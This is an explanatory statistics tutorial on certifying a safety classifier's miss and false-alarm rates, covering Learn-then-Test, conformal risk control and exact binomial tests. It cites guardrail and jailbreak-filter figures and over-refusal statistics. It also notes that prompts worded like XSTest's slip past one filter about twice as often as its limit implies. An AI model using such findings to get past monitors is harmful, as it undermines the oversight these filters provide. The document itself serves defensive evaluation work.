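# Certifying a safety classifier's miss rate and false-alarm rate together with multiple testing

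## Two error rates, one threshold, and what a certificate says

A safety classifier is a program, usually a trained machine-learning model, that reads an input and scores how likely it is to be harmful. The input can be a prompt typed into a chatbot, an answer the chatbot has drafted, or a command an AI agent is about to run. A filter built on the classifier flags every input whose score reaches a chosen threshold, and usually blocks it. Such filters make two kinds of mistake, letting some harmful inputs through and flagging some harmless ones.

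An operator who wants both mistakes to be rare has to pick the threshold using a limited number of labelled examples, and error rates measured on a few hundred examples only estimate the rates in use. Some statistical methods account for this uncertainty. The operator sets a limit for each error rate and an acceptable probability of failure. The method then returns either a threshold or nothing, and the chance that it returns a threshold that breaks either limit is no greater than the probability the operator accepted. This guarantee comes from the theory of multiple hypothesis testing, which deals with the errors that accumulate when someone runs many tests.

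### The two error rates

Write $s$ for the score and $t$ for the threshold, so that the filter flags an input when $s \ge t$. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful inputs that the filter fails to flag. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless inputs that it flags:

$$\text{miss}(t) = P(s < t \mid \text{harmful}), \qquad \text{fa}(t) = P(s \ge t \mid \text{harmless}).$$

Machine-learning papers mostly use the names false-negative rate and false-positive rate for the same quantities.

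Each rate is measured on only one class of input, so neither depends on how common harmful inputs are. Other measures do, such as the false omission rate, which is the share of harmful inputs among everything the filter lets pass. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026), a comparison of ways to set thresholds, puts its limit on this rate. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a filter that flags nothing has a false omission rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 100%.

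Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives both rates for a working filter that checks the commands of the company's coding agent before they run. A fast first stage flagged 8.5% of ordinary commands and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage rechecks only the flagged commands, so it can clear false alarms but can't catch dangerous commands that the first stage missed. With both stages running, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.4% and the miss rate rose to 17%. The miss rate is less reliable because it was measured on 52 real commands, compared with 10,000 for the false-alarm rate. The filter missed about nine of the 52, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

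In a filter with a single threshold, no change of threshold can lower both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. When the threshold rises from $t$ to $t'$, every harmful input that scores below $t$ also scores below $t'$, so the miss rate stays the same or rises. Every harmless input that scores at or above $t'$ also scores at or above $t$, so the false-alarm rate stays the same or falls.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, measured this trade on a filter in front of a small chatbot. The filter used Jev, a model that returns a probability for a judgment the developer specifies, and the test set held 720 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. At a threshold of 0.51 the system refused 10.0% of the harmless prompts and answered 2.4% of the harmful ones. At 0.765 it refused 4.0% and answered 4.6%. (These are rates for the whole system, in which the chatbot itself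 turned down a few prompts that the filter had passed.)

The trade-off between the miss rate and the false-alarm rate is usually drawn as a *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic). Each threshold gives one point, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful inputs caught, which is one minus the miss rate, on the vertical axis. When the threshold is above every score, the filter flags nothing and the point is in the bottom-left corner. As the threshold falls, the point moves up and to the right until it reaches the top-right corner, where the filter flags everything. A perfect classifier's curve passes through the top-left corner, and a score unrelated to harm gives the diagonal.

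Limits $\alpha_{\text{miss}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{fa}}$ on the two rates define a box in the top-left corner of this picture, with width $\alpha_{\text{fa}}$ and height $\alpha_{\text{miss}}$. A threshold meets both limits exactly when its point on the curve lies in the box. A weak classifier's curve can pass below the box, in which case no threshold meets both limits.

People often summarize such a curve with one number, such as the area under it, which measures how well the classifier ranks harmful inputs above harmless ones. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of error control in image classification, points out that ranking metrics do not determine a threshold. Jev had an average precision of 0.997 on the 970 prompts, where 1 is a perfect ranking, but the operator still had to choose between refusing 4% and 10% of harmless prompts.

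### Why the best-looking threshold tends to break its limit

The natural way to choose a threshold fails more often than one would expect. This method computes both error rates at many thresholds on a *calibration set*, meaning labelled examples not used in training, and keeps the best threshold that stays within the limits.

The observed rate at any threshold is the true rate plus sampling error. A threshold can therefore look acceptable because its true rate is low or because the calibration set happened to contain few examples it gets wrong. Choosing the threshold that looks best favours thresholds whose observed rates are below their true rates by chance.

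Suppose an operator has 500 harmful calibration examples and wants a miss rate of at most 5%. To keep false alarms down, the operator picks the highest threshold that misses at most 25 of the 500. With no tied scores, that threshold is the 26th-lowest harmful score. Its true miss rate exceeds 5% exactly when 25 or fewer of the examples come from the lowest-scoring 5% of the harmful population. The number that do follows a binomial distribution with 500 draws and probability 0.05, so the chance that the true miss rate exceeds the limit is about 55%.

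So a rule that appears to enforce the limit picks a threshold whose true miss rate exceeds it slightly more than half the time. With a very large calibration set, the typical overshoot shrinks, but the chance of exceeding the limit settles near one half. At 500 examples, the true miss rate of the chosen threshold varies by about one percentage point either way.

In the Jev study, Cognetti and Krishnamachari searched for the best thresholds on the same 970 prompts they used to score them, so they call the resulting optima exploratory. As a check, they also picked a threshold on 60% of the prompts, capping refusals of harmless prompts at 10%, and tested it on the other 40%. There the system refused 14.0% of harmless prompts.

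That result is in the direction the argument predicts, but it is weak evidence on its own. The held-out part contained only 100 harmless prompts, and a filter with a true false-alarm rate of exactly 10% would refuse 14 or more of them about 12% of the time.

Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, trained 12 versions of an image classifier and set a limit of 20% on its error rate. They then randomly split the remaining images into a calibration set and an evaluation set 100 times. Each time, they chose the version with the lowest error on the calibration set. In 53% of the runs, that version exceeded the limit on the evaluation set. Some of these overshoots must be noise in the evaluation, since a finite set of images gives only an estimate of the error rate. But with more than half the runs over the limit, the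 operator has very little assurance that the chosen version meets it.

### Testing instead of tuning

A *setting* is one complete choice of everything tunable in the filter. With a single threshold, it is just a value of $t$. To certify a setting with a hypothesis test, the operator starts by assuming that the setting breaks its limit. This assumption is the *null hypothesis*. The operator certifies the setting only if the data provide strong enough evidence to reject the null hypothesis.

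A *p-value* is a number between 0 and 1, computed from the calibration data, that measures the strength of the evidence. Its definition requires only that, if a setting breaks its limit, the p-value is at most $u$ with probability at most $u$, for every $u$. For example, such a setting produces a p-value of 0.01 or less in at most 1% of calibration sets. Several formulas exist for computing a p-value from a count of misses or false alarms.

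The probability in a p-value refers to the calibration sets one might have drawn. The setting either breaks its limit or doesn't, so a p-value of 0.01 doesn't mean that the setting has a 1% chance of breaking its limit.

To test a single setting, we choose a *failure probability* $\delta$, such as 10%, before looking at the data, and certify the setting if its p-value is at most $\delta$. By the defining property of a p-value, a bad setting is certified with probability at most $\delta$. The test doesn't bound the probability of rejecting a setting that meets its limits, so that mistake can happen far more often. A large p-value therefore doesn't prove that a setting is bad, because the calibration set may have been too small.

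Searching over many settings makes it more likely that one passes by luck, which is the same problem that spoiled naive tuning. Farzaneh and Simeone calculate that with 50 independent tests, each with a 1% chance of a false claim, the chance of at least one false claim is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39.5%. The inflation is usually milder in practice because nearby thresholds tested on the same examples make nearly the same mistakes, so the tests are far from independent. How much milder depends on the unknown score distribution, so a guarantee cannot rely on this reduction.

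The operator needs to control the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of certifying at least one setting that breaks a limit. A procedure that keeps this probability at or below $\delta$ corrects for searching over multiple settings.

### Learn-then-Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Annals of Applied Statistics* in 2025) turned these ingredients into a general three-step recipe for choosing the settings of a trained model. As the title suggests, the model is trained first, and calibration data are then used to test a list of candidate settings without changing the model itself. The recipe assumes nothing about how the model works, how good it is, or the shape of the data distribution, but the calibration examples must be independent draws from that distribution.

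1. List the candidate settings $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N$. For each one, take as null hypothesis that it breaks a limit. With two limits, the null hypothesis for $\lambda_j$ is that its miss rate exceeds $\alpha_{\text{miss}}$ or its false-alarm rate exceeds $\alpha_{\text{fa}}$, or both.
2. Compute a valid p-value for each null hypothesis from the calibration set.
3. Feed the p-values to a multiple-testing rule that keeps the family-wise error rate at or below $\delta$. Return the set $\hat\Lambda$ of all settings whose null hypothesis the rule rejects.

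The certificate covers both error rates jointly because the null hypothesis in step 1 uses "or". A setting with a very low miss rate still counts as bad if its false-alarm rate is just over its limit, and it should pass only by chance.

The simplest rule for step 3 is the Bonferroni correction, which certifies a setting when its p-value is at most $\delta/N$. Rules that test the settings in an order fixed beforehand can often do better. Any rule works if it controls the family-wise error rate even when the p-values depend on one another. They do here because they all come from the same examples.

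The main theorem, written for two limits, is

$$P\big(\text{every } \lambda \in \hat\Lambda \text{ has } \text{miss}(\lambda) \le \alpha_{\text{miss}} \text{ and } \text{fa}(\lambda) \le \alpha_{\text{fa}}\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where the probability is over the draw of the calibration set. The proof takes two lines. The event inside the brackets fails only if some surviving setting breaks a limit. Such a survivor is a true null hypothesis that the rule rejected, and the rule lets that happen with probability at most $\delta$.

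When the event holds, it holds for every survivor at once, so it holds for whichever one the operator picks, for any reason. The operator may therefore go back to the same calibration set and choose the survivor with the lowest observed false-alarm rate. Reusing the data this way would ordinarily invalidate the guarantee, as it did in naive tuning, but it does no harm here because the correction in step 3 already covers every choice the operator could make.

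The theorem covers any choice within $\hat\Lambda$, but it no longer applies if someone adds new candidates after seeing the results or relaxes a limit until something passes.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the recipe on a problem with two limits. Their image classifier had to reject at most 5% of familiar images as foreign. For each image it accepted, it gave a set of possible labels, which could omit the true label at most 1% of the time. They searched about a million pairs of thresholds using 8,000 calibration images, with $\delta$ at 10%, and repeated the experiment over 1,000 random splits of the data. Their procedure broke the limits in 10% of the splits. This is the full rate that $\delta$ allows, so the procedure was not overly cautious, though a guarantee covering a million candidates could easily have been.

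An empty $\hat\Lambda$ counts as a success under the theorem, because the procedure has certified nothing false. If a classifier is so weak that no threshold meets both limits, every certificate issued for it is false, and the theorem guarantees only that the procedure issues one for at most a fraction $\delta$ of calibration sets. An operator holding a certificate made with $\delta$ at 10% therefore cannot conclude that it has a 90% chance of being true. The 10% limits how often the procedure issues a false certificate across all runs, including those that certify nothing.

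In Farzaneh and Simeone's image experiment, naive selection went over the limit 53% of the time and Learn-then-Test 3% of the time across the same splits, against an allowance of 20%. As they describe the two procedures, both finish by choosing the version with the lowest observed error, which also has the smallest p-value. So whenever Learn-then-Test certified anything, it returned the same version as naive selection, and the whole gap between 53% and 3% must come from runs in which it certified nothing. The method is designed to certify nothing when the evidence is weak, but this means that it went over the limit less often only because it gave fewer answers.

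### What the certificate covers

The certificate is a claim that the filter's population miss rate and false-alarm rate are both within their limits. These are the rates the filter would have on an endless supply of inputs from the source that produced the calibration set. The claim depends on the calibration examples being independent draws from that source and on future inputs coming from the same place. *ShiftGuard* states that a closely related guarantee does not apply to individual images, the particular test sample, or arbitrary changes in the data.

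A certificate doesn't cover individual inputs, because you can't tell from an error rate which inputs the classifier gets wrong. A filter with a certified miss rate of 5% may miss one particular phrasing of a dangerous request every time.

The certificate doesn't cover the miss rate in any particular batch of inputs, because batches vary. If the true miss rate is exactly 5%, the filter will miss eight or more of the next 100 harmful inputs about 13% of the time. Eight misses in such a batch therefore don't show that the certificate is wrong.

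The certificate also doesn't guarantee that errors are spread evenly over kinds of input. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that all the errors may fall in one subgroup while the overall rate stays within its limit. In the Jev results, at a threshold of 0.5, the filter failed to block 22 of the 720 harmful prompts, a miss rate of 3.1%. It missed 3 of 520 (0.6%) on AdvBench, whose requests are mostly blatant, but 19 of 200 (9.5%) on the unsafe half of XSTest, whose prompts are deliberately worded much like harmless ones. The pooled rate would meet a 5% limit, but an attacker who wrote prompts like those in XSTest would get through almost twice as often as that limit suggests.

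A change of source voids the certificate, because the miss rate is an average over some mix of harmful inputs, and a different mix gives a different rate even if nobody changes the filter. Anthropic's command filter missed 17% of the 52 dangerous actions taken from real sessions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a later study with 1,053 paid testers, in which the filter blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands planted in their sessions, a miss rate of 11%. On synthetic attacks written by the safety company Apollo Research, it missed 7%. Anthropic had strengthened the filter along the way, so the three figures don't describe one fixed system. The company also warns against taking the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, and the same warning would apply to a certificate computed from those attacks.

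## Setting the two limits and gathering calibration examples

### A share of harmful inputs or of all traffic

A limit of 0.1% on misses can be strict or meaningless, depending on what the 0.1% is a share of. Write $\pi$ for the share of the traffic that is harmful. The share of all inputs that are harmful and get past the filter is then

$$P(\text{harmful and missed}) = \pi \cdot \text{miss}(t).$$

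If one input in 1,000 is harmful, a filter that misses 60% of the harmful inputs misses only 0.06% of all inputs. It would meet a limit of 0.1% of all inputs, so the limit $\alpha_{\text{miss}}$ has to apply to the fraction of harmful inputs missed.

The choice hardly matters for false alarms, because nearly all traffic is harmless. The share of live traffic that the filter flags is $\pi(1-\text{miss}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{fa}$, so the false-alarm rate can be only slightly above the live flag rate. An operator can find this upper bound without labelling anything. Unlabelled live traffic gives no such bound on the miss rate, because a missed input looks like any other input that passed.

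Many statistical tests expect a plain average over all the examples, and the miss rate is an average over only some of them. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, give a way to turn one into the other. Score each harmful example 1 if the filter misses it and 0 if not, and score every harmless example $\alpha$, whatever the filter does with it. Then

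$$\text{miss}(t) \le \alpha \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad E\big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{harmful and missed}\} + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{harmless}\}\big] \le \alpha.$$

The expectation on the right equals $\pi\,\text{miss}(t) + (1-\pi)\alpha$. Subtracting $(1-\pi)\alpha$ from both sides leaves $\pi\,\text{miss}(t) \le \pi\alpha$, and dividing by $\pi$ gives the limit on the miss rate. The argument works for any $\pi$ above zero.

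With 400 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples, 11 misses and a limit of 5%, the observed miss rate is 11/400, or 2.75%. The rewritten average is $(11 + 0.05 \times 2{,}000)/2{,}400$, or 4.625%. Both are under 5%, but the margin is six times smaller for the rewritten average because only the harmful examples, one in six, provide information about misses. The sampling noise shrinks by about the same factor, so a test that accounts for the smaller variance loses almost no power, but a test that assumes only that scores lie between 0 and 1 loses some. An operator who collected the two classes separately can skip the rewriting and count errors within each class.

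Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues set two limits so that they could speed up a language model without losing too much accuracy on any one class. On a task with three classes, they capped the accuracy loss in the worst class at 15% and varied the cap on the average loss from 2.5% to 20%. When the average cap was tight, it determined how far they could speed up the model. As they loosened it, the worst-class cap determined this instead, so an average cap alone would have allowed a larger accuracy loss in one class.

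### What the limits mean for reviewers

A reviewer who opens a flagged input wants to know how likely it is to be harmful. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi\,(1-\text{miss})}{\pi\,(1-\text{miss}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{fa}}.$$

Suppose one input in 1,000 is harmful, the miss rate is 5% and the false-alarm rate is 2%. A million inputs then include 1,000 harmful ones, and the filter flags 950 of them, along with 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless ones. About 4.5% of the 20,930 flagged inputs are harmful, so the reviewer reads about 22 flagged inputs for each harmful one.

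A better miss rate barely helps. Halving it to 2.5% raises the share of correct flags from 4.5% to 4.7%. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps a great deal, as these figures for the same traffic and a 5% miss rate show:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million inputs | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.4% | 3,996 | 19.2% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 48.7% |
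| 0.05% | 500 | 65.5% |

An operator can also base the false-alarm limit on how many flags the review team can read. If the team can read 5,000 flags per million inputs and 950 of them will be correct, the other 4,050 can be false alarms, which is a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%.

The share of correct flags in a calibration set does not predict the share in live use. On 400 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples, a filter with the same 5% and 2% error rates would flag 380 harmful inputs and 40 harmless ones, so about 90% of its flags would be correct, compared with 4.5% on the live traffic. To predict the live share, the operator needs a separate estimate of $\pi$, and any mistake in that estimate carries over to the prediction.

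### Whether to limit false alarms or only minimise them

The operator can put a hard limit on both error rates, or limit one and make the other as low as possible. The right choice depends largely on what happens to a flagged input.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic capped false alarms but not misses. It tried combinations of thresholds for two classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers, and kept the combination that caught the most jailbreaks within three caps. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the false-alarm rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points over a system without the filters. On single-turn WildChat prompts, it could be at most 5%. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful,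 it could rise by at most 5 points. These caps applied to observed rates, so the selection is biased towards thresholds that did well by chance, as in any tuning of this kind.

The successor system uses two classifiers in sequence. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set the threshold of the second, more accurate classifier so that on its own it would flag 0.1% of WildChat. They set the threshold of the first classifier, which uses less compute, to limit misses, so that it flagged the vast majority of the attacks in Anthropic's internal test sets. The first classifier then passed about 10% of traffic to the second. That would be far too many requests to refuse, but a false alarm at the first stage only adds some computation, so there was little reason to put a hard limit on that stage's false-alarm rate.

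A limit on misses alone is too weak for a filter that blocks what it flags, because even a bad classifier can meet it by flagging everything.

### False-alarm rates that developers report

Anthropic's published figures for its own filters are mostly well below 2%. The filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 conversations from the company's chatbot, which is about 19 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on live traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05%. The figure for the company's command filter is 0.4%.

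The 0.05% counts correct flags as well as false ones, so it is a ceiling on the false-alarm rate. The filter is meant to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If one conversation in 1,000 contained such a request, a filter flagging one in 2,000 would miss at least half of them. Either the base rate is well below one in 1,000 or the filter misses a large share of these conversations, and we can't tell which from the flag rate alone.

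Developers accept more false alarms when a flag leads to review. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 assess each conversation for misuse right after answering and attach a priority score for human reviewers. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the model flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Those percentages are hard to turn into a miss rate because the stronger classifier supplied the labels, so a harmful conversation that neither flagged doesn't count as a miss.

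Some announcements give only a relative change. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update cut biology-related "fallbacks", or handoffs of a query to a less capable model, by about 85% in the company's tests. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) adds that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting out more conservative and would improve the safeguards over time. An 85% cut could be a fall from 2% to 0.3% or from 0.2% to 0.03%, and some of the flags removed may have been correct. The update's effect on misses has to be measured separately. Raising a threshold alone cannot lower the miss rate, but a better classifier can lower both error rates.

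A filter that otherwise looks good can miss most harmful inputs when it has to meet a strict limit on false alarms. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) examined a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. When the false-alarm rate had to stay within 1%, the guard kept only about 10% of its usual recall (the share of harmful inputs it catches). At that ratio, a guard that normally catches 80% of harmful inputs would catch about 8%.

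This happened because the guard gave 99.8% of inputs a score of zero or one, so almost every threshold produced the same filter. If more than 1% of harmless inputs score about as high as the harmful ones, an operator can remove those false alarms only by losing most of the correct flags too. Na tested one such guard, so the 10% may not carry over to others, but tied scores would cause the same problem in any classifier. Before choosing a limit, it helps to plot the scores of some examples set aside for the purpose, to see how many distinct thresholds there are.

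Na built a competing guard that answers in a single pass and spreads its scores out. That gives the operator thresholds to choose from, but doesn't guarantee that any of them is good. When the guard checked answers sentence by sentence with a threshold of 0.5, it cut off 95.0% of harmful answers and 28.5% of harmless ones. An operator with a 1% false-alarm limit would need a much higher threshold, and the guard would then miss more harmful answers.

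### A guarantee for most calibration sets or on average

Learn-then-Test gives a high-probability guarantee, which holds for at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of calibration sets. *Conformal risk control* gives a weaker guarantee that the error rate meets its limit on average over calibration sets. Some sets may lead to a threshold whose error rate exceeds the limit, as long as others lead to error rates well below it.

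The method is very simple to use. With $n$ harmful calibration examples and a limit $\alpha$ on the miss rate, the operator picks the highest threshold for which

$$\frac{\text{misses}(t) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha.$$

The added 1 stands for the next harmful input, counted as a miss because nobody has seen it yet. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proves the guarantee by comparing this threshold with an imaginary one, which the operator would pick if they could see the next harmful input too. The imaginary threshold is the highest one that misses at most a share $\alpha$ of all $n+1$ inputs. The real threshold is never higher, because it already counts the next input as a miss, and a lower threshold can't miss more. The next input is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so the imaginary threshold misses it with probability at most $\alpha$, and so does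 the real one.

The probability in this guarantee is taken over both the calibration set and the next input, which makes it very different from a high-probability guarantee. With 500 harmful examples and a 5% limit, conformal risk control allows 24 misses, one fewer than naive tuning. If no scores are tied, the miss rate averages just under 5% across calibration sets, but it exceeds 5% for about 47% of them, compared with 55% for naive tuning.

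A guarantee that holds on average can be enough for an operator who recalibrates every week or runs filters for hundreds of customers, because good and bad calibration draws offset each other. An operator who calibrates once and runs the filter for a year has only one draw, and a nearly even chance that the filter will exceed the limit all year. For a limit on harmful inputs, I expect most operators to want the high-probability guarantee, which requires a larger margin or more data.

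Conformal risk control also requires the error to move in only one direction as the threshold rises. Misses and false alarms each do this, but the share of flags that are wrong can rise or fall, because a higher threshold removes both correct and incorrect flags. Angelopoulos notes that the original rule can fail arbitrarily badly in such cases. His extension handles them by adding a slack term to the limit. This term is larger when removing one example can change the chosen threshold a lot. Learn-then-Test doesn't require the error to move in one direction, because it tests each setting separately.

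### An average guarantee in DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for sequences that code for dangerous proteins. *CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) used conformal risk control to set the threshold of such a filter, with a 5% limit on the miss rate and no limit on the false-alarm rate. The filter combined three signals: the sequence's similarity to known toxin sequences, five language models' verdicts on the protein's description, and the description's similarity to descriptions of known toxins.

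The data were 200 toxins and 400 harmless proteins from a public database. To imitate an unfamiliar threat, Hasan held out each of ten biological families of toxin-producing organisms in turn and calibrated on 51 to 58 toxins from the others. The filter missed none of the held-out toxins. It flagged one of the 20 harmless proteins tested with the sea anemone family Actiniidae and none of those tested with the other nine families.

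The test sets were small, with 5 to 29 toxins each. A filter that misses 45% of a family's toxins would still catch all five in the smallest set about one time in 20, so the perfect score for that family is weak evidence of a low miss rate.

Holding out a family also breaks the guarantee's assumption that future inputs resemble the calibration examples. Hasan corrects for this by adding an estimate of how far the two score distributions differ, which raises the ceiling on the average miss rate from 5% to between 24% and 49%, depending on the family. Even that ceiling isn't strictly proven, because the estimate is rough and could be too low.

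With sequence similarity as the only signal, the filter flagged every harmless protein in all ten tests. Toxins from an unfamiliar family look no more like known toxins than harmless proteins do, so the filter could keep misses within the limit only by flagging everything. Without a limit on false alarms, a filter can meet its guarantee on misses and still be useless, as this one was.

The study also shows how the mix of calibration examples can make a filter's flags look more reliable than they would be in use. Its test sets held one toxin for every two harmless proteins, and across all ten tests 138 of the 139 flags were correct. Far fewer than 1% of real orders are hazardous. At one hazard per 1,000 orders, with the same error rates, only about 22% of flags would be correct.

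### Collecting the examples

The size of the calibration set determines the lowest miss-rate limit an operator can certify. In conformal risk control, even a filter that catches all $n$ harmful calibration examples can't meet a limit below $1/(n+1)$. With the roughly 55 toxins in each of Hasan's calibration sets, the lowest possible limit is about 1.8%, and a limit of 0.1% would take 999 harmful examples. Guaranteeing the 0.1% limit with 95% confidence takes at least 2,995, because a filter with a miss rate of exactly 0.1% catches all $n$ examples with probability $0.999^n$, which first drops below 5% at that size.

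Harmless examples are easy to collect because a random sample of live traffic contains few harmful inputs. If one input in 1,000 is harmful, 2,000 random inputs include about two harmful ones. Counting those two as false alarms would raise the measured false-alarm rate by about 0.1 percentage points. That hardly matters for a 2% limit, and overestimating the rate is the cautious direction. For a 0.05% limit, the increase would be twice the limit, so someone would have to check the flagged inputs by hand.

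The operator has to decide which harmless inputs the false-alarm limit covers. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, tested commercial filters on innocent prompts from fields such as medicine and law that contain alarming words, which they call pseudo-harm. A filter can have a very low false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic and a high one for nurses and toxicologists. To control the rate for those users separately, the operator needs calibration examples of their prompts and a separate limit.

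Harmful examples are harder to collect than harmless ones. Finding 400 of them at random would mean reading about 400,000 inputs, so operators instead use attacks written by testers, user reports, public benchmarks or inputs flagged by another classifier. Using another classifier's flags is risky because the sample leaves out any harmful input that classifier missed. In the extreme case, the operator collects harmful examples only from inputs that the filter under test has already flagged, and the measured miss rate at the current threshold is necessarily zero.

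Examples must also be independent. Four hundred prompts made by rewording 20 originals may carry little more information than the originals, since a filter that misses one version will probably miss the rest. Taking one prompt per account, or per original attack, avoids most of the problem.

### The running example

The following example is invented, and the later sections use the same numbers. An operator wants to put a filter in front of a chatbot. The calibration set holds 400 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts. Before looking at any scores, the operator sets $\alpha_{\text{miss}}$ at 5%, $\alpha_{\text{fa}}$ at 2% and $\delta$ at 5%, and lists nine candidate thresholds. The filter then makes these errors:

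| Threshold | Misses (of 400) | Observed miss rate | False alarms (of 2,000) | Observed false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.25% | 310 | 15.5% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.75% | 150 | 7.5% |
| 0.3 | 6 | 1.5% | 70 | 3.5% |
| 0.4 | 9 | 2.25% | 38 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 11 | 2.75% | 24 | 1.2% |
| 0.6 | 17 | 4.25% | 14 | 0.7% |
| 0.7 | 28 | 7.0% | 8 | 0.4% |
| 0.8 | 47 | 11.75% | 4 | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 90 | 22.5% | 1 | 0.05% |

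The observed rates are within both limits at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, but only narrowly at 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.4, three more false alarms would have put the observed false-alarm rate over 2%, and at 0.6, four more misses would have put the observed miss rate over 5%.

Conformal risk control, applied to misses alone, allows up to 19 misses here and would pick 0.6. A high-probability certificate needs a larger margin in case the calibration set has unusually few misses by chance, so it allows fewer than 19.

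## Testing one fixed threshold against both limits

Suppose the operator in the running example chose the threshold 0.5 using other data, before scoring any of the 2,400 calibration prompts. The filter then misses 11 of the 400 harmful prompts and flags 24 of the 2,000 harmless ones. Both observed rates are within their limits, which are 5% for misses and 2% for false alarms. A p-value for each limit measures how rarely a filter whose true rate exceeds that limit would make so few errors.

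### The exact binomial test

The filter either misses a harmful example or catches it. If the examples are independent and the true miss rate is $r$, the number of misses $K$ among $n$ harmful examples follows the binomial distribution $\text{Bin}(n, r)$, like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $r$. The exact p-value for the miss limit is

$$p_{\text{miss}} = P\big(\text{Bin}(n, \alpha_{\text{miss}}) \le K\big) = \sum_{j=0}^{K} \binom{n}{j}\, \alpha_{\text{miss}}^{\,j}\,(1-\alpha_{\text{miss}})^{n-j}.$$

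This is the probability that a filter with a miss rate exactly at the limit would miss $K$ or fewer. The null hypothesis covers all miss rates above the limit, but a higher miss rate makes so few misses even less likely, so the limit is the worst case.

To check that this is a valid p-value, write $F_r(k)$ for $P(\text{Bin}(n,r) \le k)$, where $r$ is the filter's true miss rate. If the filter breaks the limit, then $r > \alpha_{\text{miss}}$, so $F_r(K) \le p_{\text{miss}}$. Then $p_{\text{miss}} \le u$ only if $F_r(K) \le u$, which requires $K \le k$, where $k$ is the largest count with $F_r(k) \le u$. The probability that $K \le k$ is $F_r(k)$, so $p_{\text{miss}} \le u$ with probability at most $u$.

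With 11 misses the p-value is 0.019, below the 5% level, so the threshold passes. The p-value would be 0.036 with 12 misses and 0.061 with 13, so the test allows at most 12. For false alarms, with 2,000 examples and a limit of 2%, the same formula gives a p-value of 0.004 for the 24 observed. It gives 0.042 for 29 and 0.060 for 30, so the test allows at most 29.

The operator therefore has to observe a miss rate of 3% or less to certify a limit of 5%, and a false-alarm rate of 1.45% or less to certify 2%. Conformal risk control, with its weaker guarantee, allowed 19 misses on the same data. The gap between the highest passing rate and the certified limit shrinks as the calibration set grows. With 4,000 harmful examples, the test would allow about 177 misses, or 4.4%.

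Angelopoulos and colleagues used the exact test in an experiment with an image classifier that could decline to answer. They counted errors only among the images it answered, because they wanted to limit the error rate on those images. An operator who counts misses only among the harmful examples does the same.

They also give a p-value for unbounded losses, based on the normal approximation. It becomes valid only as the calibration set grows, and 400 examples are too few for a 5% limit. The approximation would pass a filter with 13 misses at the 5% significance level, but a filter with a miss rate of exactly 5% makes 13 or fewer misses 6.1% of the time. Any statistics package can compute this probability exactly, so there is no reason to approximate it.

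### Losses that are not simple counts

The exact test requires every example to score either 0 or 1. An operator might instead count a missed request for a bomb recipe as a full miss and a missed insult as a tenth of one. The total would no longer follow a binomial distribution, and the test would need an inequality that holds for any loss between 0 and 1.

The simplest is Hoeffding's inequality. It says that the average loss $\hat r$ over $n$ independent examples falls $x$ or more below its true value with probability at most $e^{-2nx^2}$. Farzaneh and Simeone show that this gives a valid p-value:

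$$p^{\text{H}} = \exp\!\big(-2n\,(\alpha - \hat r)_+^2\big),$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces a negative number with zero. Setting the p-value equal to $\delta$ shows how far below the limit the average has to be:

$$\hat r \le \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 400 harmful examples and $\delta$ at 5%, the Hoeffding margin is 6.1 percentage points. This exceeds the 5% limit on the miss rate, so even a filter that missed nothing would fail, with a p-value of 0.135. For the harmless examples, the margin is 2.7 points and the limit is 2%, so no filter could pass that test either. A filter with no errors would need 600 harmful and 3,745 harmless examples to pass both Hoeffding tests, compared with 59 and 149 for the exact test.

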